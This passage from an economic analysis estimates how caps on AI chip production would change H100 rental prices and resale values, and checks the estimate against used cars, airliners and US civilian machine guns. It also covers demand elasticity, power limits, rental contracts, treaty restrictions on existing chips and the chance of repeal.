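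The lowest elasticity, 0.05 to 0.07, comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But this is a trend line across different models, and customers often pay more for a model because it is better, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if every model became more expensive at once.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) instead assumes an elasticity above one in its analysis of a computing market, on the grounds that lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Customers would then spend less in total when the price rises. The paper does not measure the elasticity.

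Customers can also respond more to a price change over several years than over a few weeks. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the response to a short-run price change from the response to a lasting fall in prices as computing capacity grows. A cap would instead cause a lasting rise in prices. Some companies would redesign their products to use fewer tokens, and others would drop planned projects.

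The growth in OpenRouter's traffic gives a loose upper limit for the long-run elasticity. Zhang and colleagues report that traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year. If falling prices explained all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.9. Better models and new customers must explain much of it, so the true elasticity is lower.

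Token prices and GPU rents are also different things. If rent makes up a share k of the price of a token, a standard result in economics gives the elasticity of demand for computing power as:

ε = k × (elasticity of demand for tokens) + (1 − k) × σ

The last term, σ, measures how easily AI companies can replace computing power with something else, such as engineers' work on better software. With k at 0.5, a token elasticity of 1.1 and σ at 0.5, ε is only 0.8. It would reach 1.5 if, for example, the token elasticity were 2 and σ were 1.

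CNAS lists several ways companies can use less compute: tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models and lower-quality service. It notes that Anthropic had already tightened its limits at peak hours. Matsuoka reports survey evidence that about 60% of enterprises were restraining their AI spending in 2026. The share of OpenRouter requests going to models priced under $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% in January to 41% by June. These changes show that customers can economise, but they don't measure the elasticity.

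The projections below use an elasticity of 1.5. This is higher than the short-run estimates, to allow for several years of adjustment, and it keeps the projected rent increases modest when demand is growing. An elasticity of 0.8 would make the annual percentage increases about twice as large.

### How fast demand might grow at a fixed rent

Recent growth in demand has been too fast to project for long. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while one-year H100 rents fell by 9% a year between late 2023 and March 2026. With an elasticity of 1.5, the rule implies that demand at a fixed rent was nearly tripling every year. If demand kept growing at that rate after a total ban on new chips, H100 rents would double every year and reach about $80 an hour after five years. The world's 20.2 million frontier chips would then earn about $10 trillion a year if each earned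 as much as an H100. Customers could pay that only if AI had become a very large part of the world economy.

Published forecasts are lower, but easy to misuse. Goldman Sachs, cited by Matsuoka, expected token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or by a factor of about 2.2 each year. Matsuoka estimates that the data a GPU must move per token falls by about 30% a year. Together, these figures imply that GPU demand would grow about 54% a year.

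The 54% figure is growth along the price path the forecaster expects, not growth at a fixed rent. If the forecast assumes that hardware costs will fall 10% a year, removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves growth of about 32%. If it assumes a fall of 30% a year, demand at a fixed rent would shrink by about 10% a year. Someone who put 54% straight into the rule could therefore predict a steep rise in rents when the forecast implied a fall.

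Demand could also weaken without a cap. Matsuoka sees a serious possibility that demand for memory bandwidth will peak around 2028, because businesses have begun to meter their AI use and trim the text they send to models.

### Rents under the three designs

To compare the designs, suppose a limit on chip numbers and a limit on computing power each allow new chips equal to 10% of today's capacity in the first year. Under a total ban, capacity shrinks by 1% a year as chips fail. The starting rent is $2.35, the elasticity is 1.5, and the H100 has six years of physical life left. Each cell shows the rent after five years, followed by the value of one H100 today, using the running cost, hours and discount rate from the earlier valuation.

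| Design | Capacity after five years (today = 100) | Demand flat | Demand up 20% a year | Demand up 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | 95 | $2.43; $55,000 | $4.46; $83,000 | $9.39; $143,000 |
| Computing-power limit | 150 | $1.79; $45,000 | $3.29; $67,000 | $6.93; $113,000 |
| Chip-count limit | 209 | $1.44; $41,000 | $2.64; $60,000 | $5.55; $100,000 |

Without a cap, the same H100 would be worth about $18,700 if rents fell 30% a year and $29,000 if they fell 18%. Every value in the table is higher. But these values don't yet allow for chip failures in the owner's own fleet, existing contracts, limits on use or the chance of repeal.

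Demand growth affects the value more than the cap's design does. Under a total ban, the value ranges from $55,000 to $143,000 depending on how fast demand grows. With demand growing 20% a year, it ranges only from $60,000 to $83,000 across the three designs.

**A total ban** would stop new hardware from making installed chips obsolete. Rents on H100s and Blackwell chips should then rise roughly together, because customers are bidding for the same fixed supply of computing. Their rents may still diverge somewhat, since new models and software can suit one generation better than another.

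**A limit on computing power** fixes how much supply can grow. If the law allows the same amount of new computing power each year, percentage growth slows as the fleet gets larger, from 10% in the first year to about 7% in the fifth. If it allows 10% of existing capacity each year, supply compounds. Rents then rise at a constant 23% a year when demand grows 50% a year, as in the first example.

Under **a limit on chip numbers**, supply growth depends partly on how much new chips improve. Matsuoka lists memory speeds of 3.35 terabytes a second for an H100, 8 for a B200 and 16 for a Rubin, an improvement of roughly 40% a year. If new chips keep improving at that rate, as assumed in the table, the same number of chips adds 10% of today's capacity in the first year and 38% in the fifth. If demand grows 20% a year, H100 rents rise for four years to about $2.67, then start to fall as supply grows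 faster than demand.

Manufacturers already move scarce capacity to their best chips when they can. In March 2026, while regulatory uncertainty was holding up H200 sales to China, Nvidia switched some production capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips, according to CNAS. Confirmed orders from American customers were the main reason, so the switch is only partial evidence of what a quota would do.

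Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets an executive council limit yearly chip production but does not specify the limit. The purpose is to stop countries from accumulating factories that they could use for a rapid breakout from the agreement. To project supply growth under such a treaty, a chip owner would have to forecast the council's decisions.

If demand at a fixed rent fell 10% a year, a limit on chip numbers would do little to slow the decline in rents. The rule gives a decline of about 16% a year, close to the 18% a year for A100s since 2020.

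### When electricity is scarce

In the Princeton CITP article, Kshirsagar forecast that H100s would become uneconomic in data centres short of power. The forecast relied partly on a Silicon Data index on which Blackwell chips were about 25 times as efficient as H100s.

The gap looks much smaller when memory speed is the limit. By Matsuoka's figures, a B200 moves about 1.8 times as much data per watt as an H100, and a Rubin moves 2.2 times as much. The gap in rents is similar, with a B200 earning about 57% more per watt than an H100 at Silicon Data's November 2026 prices. Electricity for an H100 costs only about $0.07 an hour at Matsuoka's price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner's larger cost is the H100's powered slot, meaning its share of the site's power and cooling.

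Matsuoka's rule, to replace an old chip when a new one would make more profit per watt, can be written as:

work per watt (new) × (price of work − full cost, new) > work per watt (old) × (price of work − running cost, old)

Only the full cost includes a purchase price. With Rubin at a normal price, the rule favours replacing an H100 whenever an hour of its work sells for more than about $0.66 (converted from Matsuoka's $0.11 per petabyte of data moved). H100s rented for several times that in 2026, so owners short of power should have been replacing them as fast as they could get Rubins at the normal price. Many kept their H100s because they couldn't get Rubins at that price.

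A cap would make new chips even scarcer and raise their price. Suppose an H100's worth of work still rents for $2.35 an hour. A Rubin does the work of about 5.7 H100s and draws as much power as 2.6 of them. Over four years at 70% use, it would earn about $315,000 after running costs, before discounting. A buyer with an empty powered slot could pay up to that much for the Rubin and its share of a server and network. A buyer who had to remove 2.6 working H100s to free up power would lose their earnings and could pay only about $196,000. Matsuoka's cost figures for 2027 imply an installed price of about $110,000, so in an open market both would buy.

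Under a cap, the buyers with empty slots would outbid the others. As long as they had room for all the new chips, no owner would gain by removing an H100 to make way for one. The power argument reverses when:

new chips a year × power per chip ≤ newly powered capacity + power freed by failed chips

Under a limit of one million Rubins a year, the new chips would need about 2.3 gigawatts of new capacity each year, including cooling. That is around 12% of the power used by today's 20.2 million frontier chips, if each draws about a kilowatt, as an H100 does with its overheads. A limit of one million H100-equivalents a year would allow only about 175,000 Rubins, which would need 0.4 gigawatts. A total ban would require no new capacity, and existing slots would slowly empty as chips failed.

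Where the condition fails, the scarcity value goes to the powered data-centre slot instead of the chip. An owner with its own data centre keeps that value either way, but one that rents space could lose it through higher colocation charges, even as H100 rents rise.

Rents would also depend on when the cap was imposed. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* reports that in October 2025 Amazon's chief executive thought the bottleneck might be power, and Microsoft's finance chief said the company had been short of space or power, not chips. A cap imposed then might have left new chips competing with H100s for space and power. By 2026 the chip shortage was more severe, and a cap that cut production sharply could leave half-built data centres without chips.

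That surplus of power might not last. Developers who expected the cap to continue would build fewer data centres. Under a limit on chip numbers, each new chip would also need more power. An H100 draws 700 watts and a Rubin 1,800, and Matsuoka assumes 2,200 watts for a chip released in 2029. Operators could then have reason to remove H100s again several years into the cap.

### Better software

More efficient software lets the same chips do more work, which affects customers in the same way as a lower rent. If efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of e a year, demand for computing power at a fixed rent changes at a rate of (ε − 1) × e a year, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Demand rises if ε is above one and falls if it is below one.

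Matsuoka estimates that the data moved per token falls 30% a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, this improvement alone would *raise* rents by about 13% a year, because customers would find so many new uses. With an elasticity of 1.1 it would raise them by 3%, and with 0.8 it would lower them by 9%. Since the evidence does not settle whether the elasticity is above or below one, better software could help or hurt the owner. A forecast that already includes these effects in the growth of demand would count them twice if it added them again here.

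CNAS found that efficiency gains had not reduced total demand for computing power, which grew faster than efficiency improved. That is consistent with an elasticity above one, but also with a lower elasticity if demand was also growing rapidly for other reasons.

A cap would give companies more reason to save computing power. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026), in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, studied an hour of peak traffic at Microsoft. They sent short, medium and long requests to separate groups of machines, so that a few very long requests no longer slowed everyone else's. This roughly halved the number of GPUs needed for the same traffic. Halving the computing power needed for every job in the market would cut rents by about 16% if the elasticity were 0.8, and raise them by 26% if it were 1.5. The actual effect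 would be smaller, because the saving applies to one kind of work and some companies already sort their requests.

Software can also change which chips are valuable. Matsuoka calculates that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, which takes roughly ten H100s but only three GB300s. Spreading a model over more chips slows it down. Techniques that compress models help older chips most, because they let machines with less memory run large models again. However, one of the main techniques is close to its theoretical limit, and Matsuoka considers a scenario in which efficiency gains slow from 30% to 15% a year.

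Training efficiency is improving even faster, though the rate is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their estimates for different families of models range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. They put many benchmarks on a common scale, then measured how much capability rose with training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. They attributed the gains that extra compute could not explain to better algorithms.

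Treating the sixfold figure as a fall in demand in the rent rule would be a mistake, because the figure covers training, not running finished models, and developers have generally used such savings to train stronger models. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed, compared with a recent trend of 0.55. Under a cap that left training legal, AI models might therefore keep improving at about half the recent pace, and new uses for them would support rents on the chips that run them.

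### Illicit production and uncapped hardware

Illegal factories would add to supply, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much. Under the rule, if illicit chips added 5% to world capacity every year, rents after five years would be about 15% lower than without them. An extra 5% would be about a million chips a year at today's scale, which would be hard to hide while so few factories can make them.

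Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production and three would inspect factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspections that use cameras, employee interviews and stock checks to check that a factory has the capacity it claims and makes only what it is allowed to. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require factories that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* points out that a total ban would leave less risk of diversion, since there would be no legal output to smuggle. A country with its own chip industry that stays outside the agreement is probably a larger risk to rents than diversion.

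Legal substitutes could add much more capacity than illegal ones. If a cap defined AI chips by a threshold, such as one of those Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, manufacturers could sell as many chips as they liked just below it. Only one of the eight proposals would extend export controls to chips not designed for AI. Matsuoka says some businesses already run open-weight models on small office machines and clusters of Mac minis.

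These substitutes set a ceiling on H100 rents:

highest H100 rent = hourly cost of the substitute ÷ its share of an H100's work

Suppose a gaming GPU costs $5,000 installed, costs $0.25 an hour to run and does a sixth of an H100's work. If gaming GPUs keep getting 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, the owner has to earn about 41% of the purchase price each year on top of running costs, for a total of $0.58 an hour. Customers would then pay no more than about $3.50 an hour for an H100, since six gaming GPUs could do the same work for that price. Under a total ban with demand growing 50% a year, H100 rents would reach that ceiling in about a year and a half and stop there, instead of climbing to $9.39 an hour in five years.

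The ceiling would be higher for work that gaming GPUs do badly. They have less memory and slower connections than an H100, so they are a poor substitute for training or for running the largest models. Owning the hardware is also expensive if it often sits idle. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on the same type of H100 ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how heavily customers used it. A business that needs a GPU only occasionally may prefer to rent an H100 even at a high hourly price.

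A cap on accelerators could also make their substitutes cheaper. Accelerators compete with phones and personal computers for the same advanced factory lines and memory, and CNAS reports that AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM. If the cap reduced that demand, manufacturers would have spare capacity for gaming GPUs and for chips just under the legal threshold. As those chips improved, the ceiling on H100 rents would fall, and the H100 would become obsolete despite the cap.

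## Correcting for contracts, limits on use and repeal

Few owners would collect the projected rent on every H100 from the day a cap starts, because many have already rented out their chips at fixed prices. The treaty imposing the cap might also restrict the use of existing chips, or it might not last.

The corrections below start from the middle projection, which assumes a limit on computing power and demand growing 20% a year. In that case an H100 is worth about $67,000, compared with $29,000 if there were no cap and rents fell 18% a year. The cap adds $379 million to the value of 10,000 H100s with six years of life left.

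### Who receives the higher rent

An owner might have rented out 6,000 of these GPUs for five years just before anyone expected a cap, and the other 4,000 on contracts short enough to follow the market. Five-year customers who expected rents to fall 18% a year would have agreed to a fixed rate of about $1.55 an hour, which has the same present value as the falling rents they expected. They would keep paying that rate under the cap.

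| Year | Market rent with the cap | Market rent without it | Gain to the owner | Gain to the five-year customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.42 | $2.13 | $7 million | $11 million |
| 2 | $2.57 | $1.74 | $20 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $2.74 | $1.43 | $32 million | $48 million |
| 4 | $2.94 | $1.17 | $43 million | $65 million |
| 5 | $3.17 | $0.96 | $54 million | $81 million |
| 6 | $3.42 | $0.79 | $162 million | – |

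The total gain each year is the difference between the two market rents, multiplied by 6,132 hours and 10,000 GPUs. After discounting, the gains add up to $379 million, of which the owner gets $208 million and the customers get the rest. Almost half of the owner's share comes from the sixth year, when the GPUs are close to their assumed physical limit. If the GPUs lasted only five more years, the owner would gain nothing from the 6,000 GPUs on long contracts.

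By the fifth year, those customers could sublet their GPUs for twice what they pay, if their contracts allowed it. SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up and subletting their clusters during the 2026 shortage. A customer that couldn't sublet would still pay less for computing power than its competitors.

The owner does better if its long contracts end at different times. If a fifth of the 6,000 GPUs came up for renewal each year, the owner would get $297 million.

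| Owner of 10,000 H100s | Owner's share of the $379 million |
|---|---|
| Hyperscaler that uses them all itself | $379 million |
| Neocloud with one-year contracts | $362 million |
| Owner with 60% on five-year contracts | $208 million |
| Neocloud with only five-year contracts | $93 million |

The hyperscaler's gain is rent it avoids paying, so the gain may never appear as revenue. A hyperscaler that had planned to triple its fleet could lose more from the chips it can't buy than it gains on those it has. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler rents a neocloud's cluster and sublets it to an AI lab. If both contracts have fixed prices, the lab gets the gain from higher rents.

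CoreWeave is close to the bottom row. Its contracts lasted about five years on average at the end of 2025, and most are take-or-pay, meaning that customers pay whether or not they use the capacity (CoreWeave, *2025 Annual Report*). Its backlog of signed contracts grew from $104 billion in August 2026 (Gerut, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, 2026) to $132.5 billion by November (Global Data Center Hub, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, 2026).

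The backlog equals about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so much of it must be for capacity that CoreWeave has not yet switched on. A cap could stop CoreWeave from getting the chips it needs to fulfil those contracts. CoreWeave might then lose the revenue and have to return customers' advance payments, while its existing chips stayed on contracts at the old prices.

Even at renewal, the owner may not get the full market rent. Cape Fear Advisors argues that a large customer will pay no more for an hour of computing than it would spend to produce that hour itself. Microsoft, which provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, can build its own data centres. A cap would weaken Microsoft's bargaining position, because Microsoft would have to bid for scarce chips to fill a new data centre.

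### What lenders can claim

Lenders have a fixed claim, so they do not share in higher rents. If the owner of the 10,000 H100s owed $150 million, its stake would be worth $140 million without a cap and $348 million with one, after allowing for the long contracts. The cap would raise the fleet's value by 72% but more than double the owner's stake.

The loan would magnify losses too. If an agreement forced the owner to switch off its chips, the rent that secures the loan might stop while the loan payments continued. The lenders would then have first claim on any money the contracts and servers could still bring in, and probably on any compensation.

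SemiAnalysis notes that neoclouds can match the length of a loan to the length of the customer's contract, which protects both sides if rents fall. If rents rise, the GPUs' owner should have repaid most of the debt by the time the contract is renewed, and can keep the higher rent.

Hyperscalers have fewer such obligations because they pay for most of their data centres from operating cash. CoreWeave's interest bill was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub. The company has stopped taking on new unsecured debt (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), so its next loans are likely to give lenders a claim on particular contracts or equipment. Customers are also becoming creditors. They paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance in that quarter, more than its operations brought in.

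### When an agreement restricts existing chips

An agreement that caps production can still leave old chips worth less than they would be without it, if it also restricts their use. The draft by Scher and colleagues could do this by giving governments 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Private owners could keep their chips, and a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s could stay where it is if inspectors could secure it. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely.

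The business of training large models would largely end. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do enough training to need approval. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in 17 minutes and the prohibited level in 28 hours. Chips would then be used mainly to run existing models. The draft also permits small training runs and encourages specialised work such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling and drug discovery, some of which could get exemptions for larger runs.

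The rule for rents gives a rough estimate of how much limits on use would reduce a chip's value. If training accounts for half of the demand for computing power and the agreement removes it, rents would be 37% lower at every date, assuming an elasticity of 1.5. The H100 would then be worth $38,000 instead of $67,000. If demand also stopped growing, because no better models were on the way, it would be worth $24,000. With no agreement, it would be worth more than that ($29,000) if rents fell 18% a year, and less ($18,700) if they fell 30% a year.

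Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still let owners run many models. A cluster with a very fast network would then lose the premium it earns today. Owners might struggle to run the largest models, which need ten or more H100s working together.

The harshest rule short of destruction would require owners to switch off their chips wherever inspectors could not tell whether the chips were doing prohibited work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would probably need continuous access to each site. An H100 that was switched off for its first three years would lose about $34,400 of its $67,000 value, even if the owner paid nothing for space during that time. The chip might last longer afterwards, which would recover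 some of the loss.

Owners whose chips stayed on would benefit when other owners had to shut theirs down. If inspectors kept a quarter of the world's computing power off, rents on the rest would be about 21% higher. It could therefore be worth paying more for a site that is easy to inspect.

The draft would make repair and resale harder too. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and technicians would need permission to salvage parts. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. If a country broke the rules, the coalition could make it give up its hardware, and other countries could seize or destroy chips as a last resort.

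If the government took a US owner's chips, the Constitution would entitle the owner to compensation. The draft doesn't settle whether that compensation would include the value added by scarcity. An owner that kept its chips but lost their most profitable use might get nothing.

One restriction proposed by Scher and colleagues, on research into faster or more efficient AI chips, would help owners of installed chips. Manufacturers could continue production but would have to rely mostly on existing designs, so the H100 would stop falling further behind newer chips.

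Long contracts are also more attractive to owners when limits on use are a serious possibility. An owner with a five-year contract at $1.55 an hour would keep earning that rate if market rents fell below it, provided the customer could still pay and the contract did not release customers whose work became illegal.

### How the chance of repeal reduces the gain

The simplest correction is to weight the two values by the chance that the cap lasts:

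expected value = q × value with the cap + (1 − q) × value without it

If there is an even chance of repeal, an H100 is worth about $48,000, halfway between $67,000 if the cap stays and $29,000 if it is repealed. This assumes that repeal happens at the start or not at all, but governments could repeal the cap in any year, and the largest gains come in the last years.

A better method multiplies each year's gain by the chance that the cap is still in force. If the chance of repeal in any year is x, that chance is (1 − x)^t after t years. The table assumes that rents return to the uncapped path as soon as governments repeal the cap.

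| Yearly chance of repeal | Cap lasts six years | Value of one H100 | Owner's gain, 60% on five-year contracts | Owner's gain, all on five-year contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $66,900 | $208 million | $93 million |
| 10% | 53% | $55,000 | $135 million | $52 million |
| 20% | 26% | $46,600 | $87 million | $27 million |
| 30% | 12% | $40,800 | $55 million | $13 million |
| 50% | 2% | $34,100 | $22 million | $2 million |

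A 20% yearly chance of repeal removes more than half of the gain on a single H100. The owner with only five-year contracts loses 71% of its gain, because it doesn't benefit until the sixth year. Also raising the discount rate to allow for repeal would count the same risk twice.

There is little evidence for choosing the yearly chance of repeal. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, but it provides for a review every three years. They point out that the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles also had no end date, and that the United States left it in 2019, after 32 years. A yearly chance of about 3% would fit that record, but it is a single case. A cap on AI chips would also cost companies far more revenue than a ban on one class of missile, so the pressure to repeal it would probably be greater.

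Assuming that rents drop at once is probably too pessimistic for a total ban. Chipmakers that had closed or converted their factories would need years to restart, and rents could stay high in the meantime. A limit on chip numbers would leave the factories running, so production could recover much faster.

Withdrawal by the owner's own country could be worse than repeal, because the owner would lose the chips as well as the higher rent. Under the draft, a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and then remove its large clusters from its territory or permanently disable them. A 3% yearly chance of losing the chips this way, with no compensation, would reduce an H100's value from $67,000 to about $61,400, even if the cap stayed in force everywhere else.

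### Stockpiling before the start date

Buyers would probably have plenty of warning. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their agreement in which joint declarations and exchanges of information come first, then tests of inspection methods, and only later limits. Each step would give chipmakers a reason to produce more before the limits began, and buyers a reason to stockpile.

If people expect a cap, resale prices should rise immediately, but rents could rise or fall. Chips stored in a warehouse don't add to the supply available to rent, but rents should fall once their owners install them. SemiAnalysis saw a smaller rush to buy in early 2026, when neoclouds bought hardware ahead of expected price rises, which made the shortage worse.

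A rush to install more chips before a cap could not add much on short notice. Factories were already close to their limits in 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors found in September that Nvidia's inventory covered only about a month. Longer notice would matter more, even without extra factories, because world computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A cap announced a year ahead could start with more than three times as much computing power in place as one imposed immediately.

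Suppose buyers stockpile enough extra chips to add 30% to world capacity and install them all on the day the cap starts. The H100's rent would begin at $1.97 instead of $2.35 and take more than two years to recover. The H100 would be worth about $56,700, 15% less than without the stockpile. Owners might instead install the chips gradually to wait for better rents, which would make the initial fall in rent smaller but last longer.

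For the owner with 60% of its GPUs on five-year contracts, the stockpile and a 20% yearly chance of repeal would reduce the gain from $208 million to about $60 million. This $60 million is 16% of the $379 million that the cap seemed to add, and assumes no limits on use. If all 10,000 GPUs were on short contracts, the owner would gain about $116 million.

Customers and owners who saw a cap coming would therefore want different contracts from each other. Customers would try to fix today's price for as long as possible. According to SemiAnalysis, some AI companies were already seeking terms of more than four years in spring 2026 and offering to pay over 20% in advance. An owner who expected a cap without limits on use should prefer short contracts, or long ones with rent linked to a market index. An owner who feared that the treaty imposing the cap would also restrict the use of its chips might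 do better to accept a long contract at a fixed price.

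## Checking the estimate against other goods whose production was cut

Nobody has seen how a legal cap on production affects the price of AI chips, but the supply of other durable goods has been cut sharply. Three cases have usable price records: American cars during the semiconductor shortage of 2021 and 2022, airliners since the pandemic, and civilian machine guns in the United States, where a 1986 law banned almost all new ones. Prices of existing units rose in all three.

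### Cars in 2021 and 2022

Carmakers ran short of semiconductors in 2021 and built fewer cars. New registrations give a rough idea of how long the shortfall lasted. According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), they passed 16 million in 2024 for the first time since 2019. They had been below that level for four years, starting with the pandemic year of 2020.

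The best record of used-vehicle prices is the Manheim index, which covers completed sales at Manheim's US auctions and adjusts for mileage and the mix of models. In January 2022 it was 46% higher than a year earlier, according to the economics blog Calculated Risk (2022). A second index, from the pricing firm Black Book, was 72% higher than in January 2020, according to Auto Remarketing's *Wholesale vehicle prices remain at historic highs, but becoming more stable* (2022).

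Some nearly new cars cost more than new ones. Auto Remarketing's *Used Car Prices Archives* gives a premium of 20.2% for a one-year-old Chevrolet Corvette and 17.8% for a one-year-old Tesla Model 3. The price of a new car usually limits the price of a used one, but long waiting lists had removed that limit, as a production cap could do for H100s.

The 46% rise was very large for the number of missing cars. A shortfall of even four million cars a year would have been only 1.4% of the 289 million vehicles that S&P Global Mobility counts on American roads. People who need a car immediately will pay a lot more for one, but demand had probably also risen, partly because of the government's pandemic payments, so the 46% overstates the effect of the production cut alone.

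The shortage was also expected to be short. In January 2022 Cox Automotive (2022), which owns Manheim, forecast that normal price declines would return in the second half of the year. By January 2023 the index had fallen 12.8%, as Calculated Risk (2023), in *Wholesale Used Car Prices Increased in January, Down 12.8% Year-over-year*, reported. The index stood at 205.9 in September 2026, according to Cox Automotive's *Manheim Used Vehicle Value Index Declines in September as Third-Quarter Depreciation Accelerates* (2026). That is about 20% below the January 2022 level implied by the 12.8% fall. (The implied level is 258, while the figure published at the time was 238, so Manheim seems to have revised the index.)

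Anyone who bought a used car at the peak and sold it a year later lost that 12.8% on top of a year's normal depreciation. An investor who bought H100s during a scare about a cap could lose money in the same way.

Cars are weaker evidence that owners delay retirement. The average age of American vehicles reached 12.8 years in 2025, up two months for the second year running, but average age rises whenever fewer new cars join the fleet, even if owners scrap old ones at the usual rate. According to Automotive Fleet, owners scrapped 4.5% of vehicles a year as of January 2023 and 4.6% as of January 2024. Aftermarket Matters' *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) reports that scrappage between 2015 and 2025 averaged about a fifth lower than in the previous 15 years, so people had begun keeping cars longer well before the shortage.

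### Airliners since the pandemic

The airliner shortage has lasted much longer. In *Supply Chain Study Highlights*, a presentation for the airlines' trade body IATA, Stuart Fox estimates that manufacturers have delivered about 5,340 fewer aircraft than they would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. That shortfall equals just under a fifth of the active fleet. Engines are the main bottleneck, and manufacturers have been parking aircraft that are complete except for their engines.

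About 41% of the world's commercial aircraft are leased, according to CAPA's *The power behind the fleet*, so there are records of aircraft rents as well as prices. How much rents have risen depends heavily on the starting year. IATA (2025) puts the increase since 2019 at 20% to 30%. *Push and pull factors on aircraft lease rates 2026* (Matthews, Naughton and Griffin, 2026) cites increases since 2021 of 60% to 75% for two older types, the Boeing 737-800 and the Airbus A320ceo, and 27% to 35% for their successors.

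Much of the larger increase is a recovery from the pandemic, when rents on the older types fell the most. Since 2019, rents have risen roughly in line with American consumer prices, so they have risen little in real terms. Matthews and colleagues work for SMBC Aviation Capital, a lessor that benefits when people believe rents are strong, while IATA represents the airlines that pay those rents.

The rent figures since 2021 also compare aircraft of the same age, such as a ten-year-old 737-800 now with a ten-year-old one in 2021. An owner who has kept the same aircraft since then has gained less, because it is now five years older.

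Aircraft deliveries also fell far below trend in 2020, but rents dropped because airlines had grounded much of their fleets. Demand for chips might collapse in the same way under a treaty that restricted their use as well as their production, and the cap would then not raise the value of installed chips.

Evidence of delayed retirement is better for airliners than for cars. *Plane insights* (Matthews and colleagues, 2026) finds that airliners' average age at retirement has risen by just under two years since 2023. Airlines retired 301 aircraft in the first half of 2023 and 216 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 28%. In 2025 they retired only 1.3% of the fleet, at an average age of 24.6, compared with a historical average of 24. Early retirements of some young aircraft, including A320s with troublesome Pratt & Whitney engines, kept the 2025 average down.

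Owners have also put more money into old aircraft. Airlines including Emirates and Air France are refitting the cabins of their Boeing 777-300ERs, and such refits usually last 8 to 12 years. Some engines that owners had planned to break up for parts are staying in service. This supports the earlier argument that more broken GPUs would be worth repairing under a cap.

A spike in fuel prices in 2026 tested whether airlines would keep their older jets, which burn more fuel. In April, Aviation Week's *No Sign Of Retirement Uptick Amid High Oil Prices* reported no sign of a wave of retirements. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Retirements Climb 29% In 2026, Still Below Historical Norms* (2026) later found a 29% increase through October. Matthews and colleagues saw no increase in the first half of the year, but they warn that retirements respond late. Their count and Aviation Week's may also cover different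 aircraft. High electricity prices could likewise lead owners to retire some old chips during a shortage, after a delay.

The shortage continues, and IATA's *From Disruption to Constraint* (2025) forecasts no return to normal before 2031, and possibly not until 2034. CAPA reported in November 2026 that lease rates were still rising. The lessor AerCap made a record adjusted profit of $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Airways' *AerCap Reports Record US$1bn Adjusted Quarterly Profit* (2026). That quarter included $353 million in gains from selling assets for more than their value in AerCap's accounts.

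### Civilian machine guns since 1986

On 19 May 1986 the United States stopped registering new machine guns for private owners. People could still buy and sell the guns already registered, and manufacturers could still supply the police and the military. The law is now 40 years old, which makes it the nearest match to a lasting total ban on new chips.

Manufacturers knew the deadline was coming, and Frank Iannamico wrote in the magazine *Small Arms Review* in 2017 that they worked overtime to make and register guns before it. Some registered small conversion parts, which legally counted as machine guns. He reports that prices doubled overnight despite the stockpile.

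The record of later prices is thin. It consists of old magazine advertisements, a price guide compiled from dealers, auctions and gun shows, and scattered auction results, and many of the people who supply the figures sell guns. The main figures are:

| Gun | Earlier price | Later price | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colt M16A1 | About $500 before the ban | $2,100 in 1992 | About 13% after the first doubling |
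| Thompson M1 | About $9,000 in 2004 | Almost $27,000 in 2017 | 9% |
| Heckler & Koch MP5 | Almost $12,000 in 2003 | $42,000 in 2017 | 9% |

The M16A1 prices come from a later article by Iannamico. The others come from the Machine Gun Price Guide, as quoted in *This Machine Gun Merchant Sold Hundreds of Fully Automatic Weapons Last Year* (Davies, 2018). None of the prices are adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would lower the yearly increases after 2003 by about two percentage points.

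The ban does not account for all of this increase. Iannamico thinks the main reason for the steepest increases was the internet, which showed many more people that they could legally own a machine gun. Prices were also rising before 1986. A chart in one dealer's sales catalogues showed an increase of 2,080% between 1965 and 1979, or about 25% a year. That is faster than any increase in the table, though the dealer stood to gain from advertising large increases.

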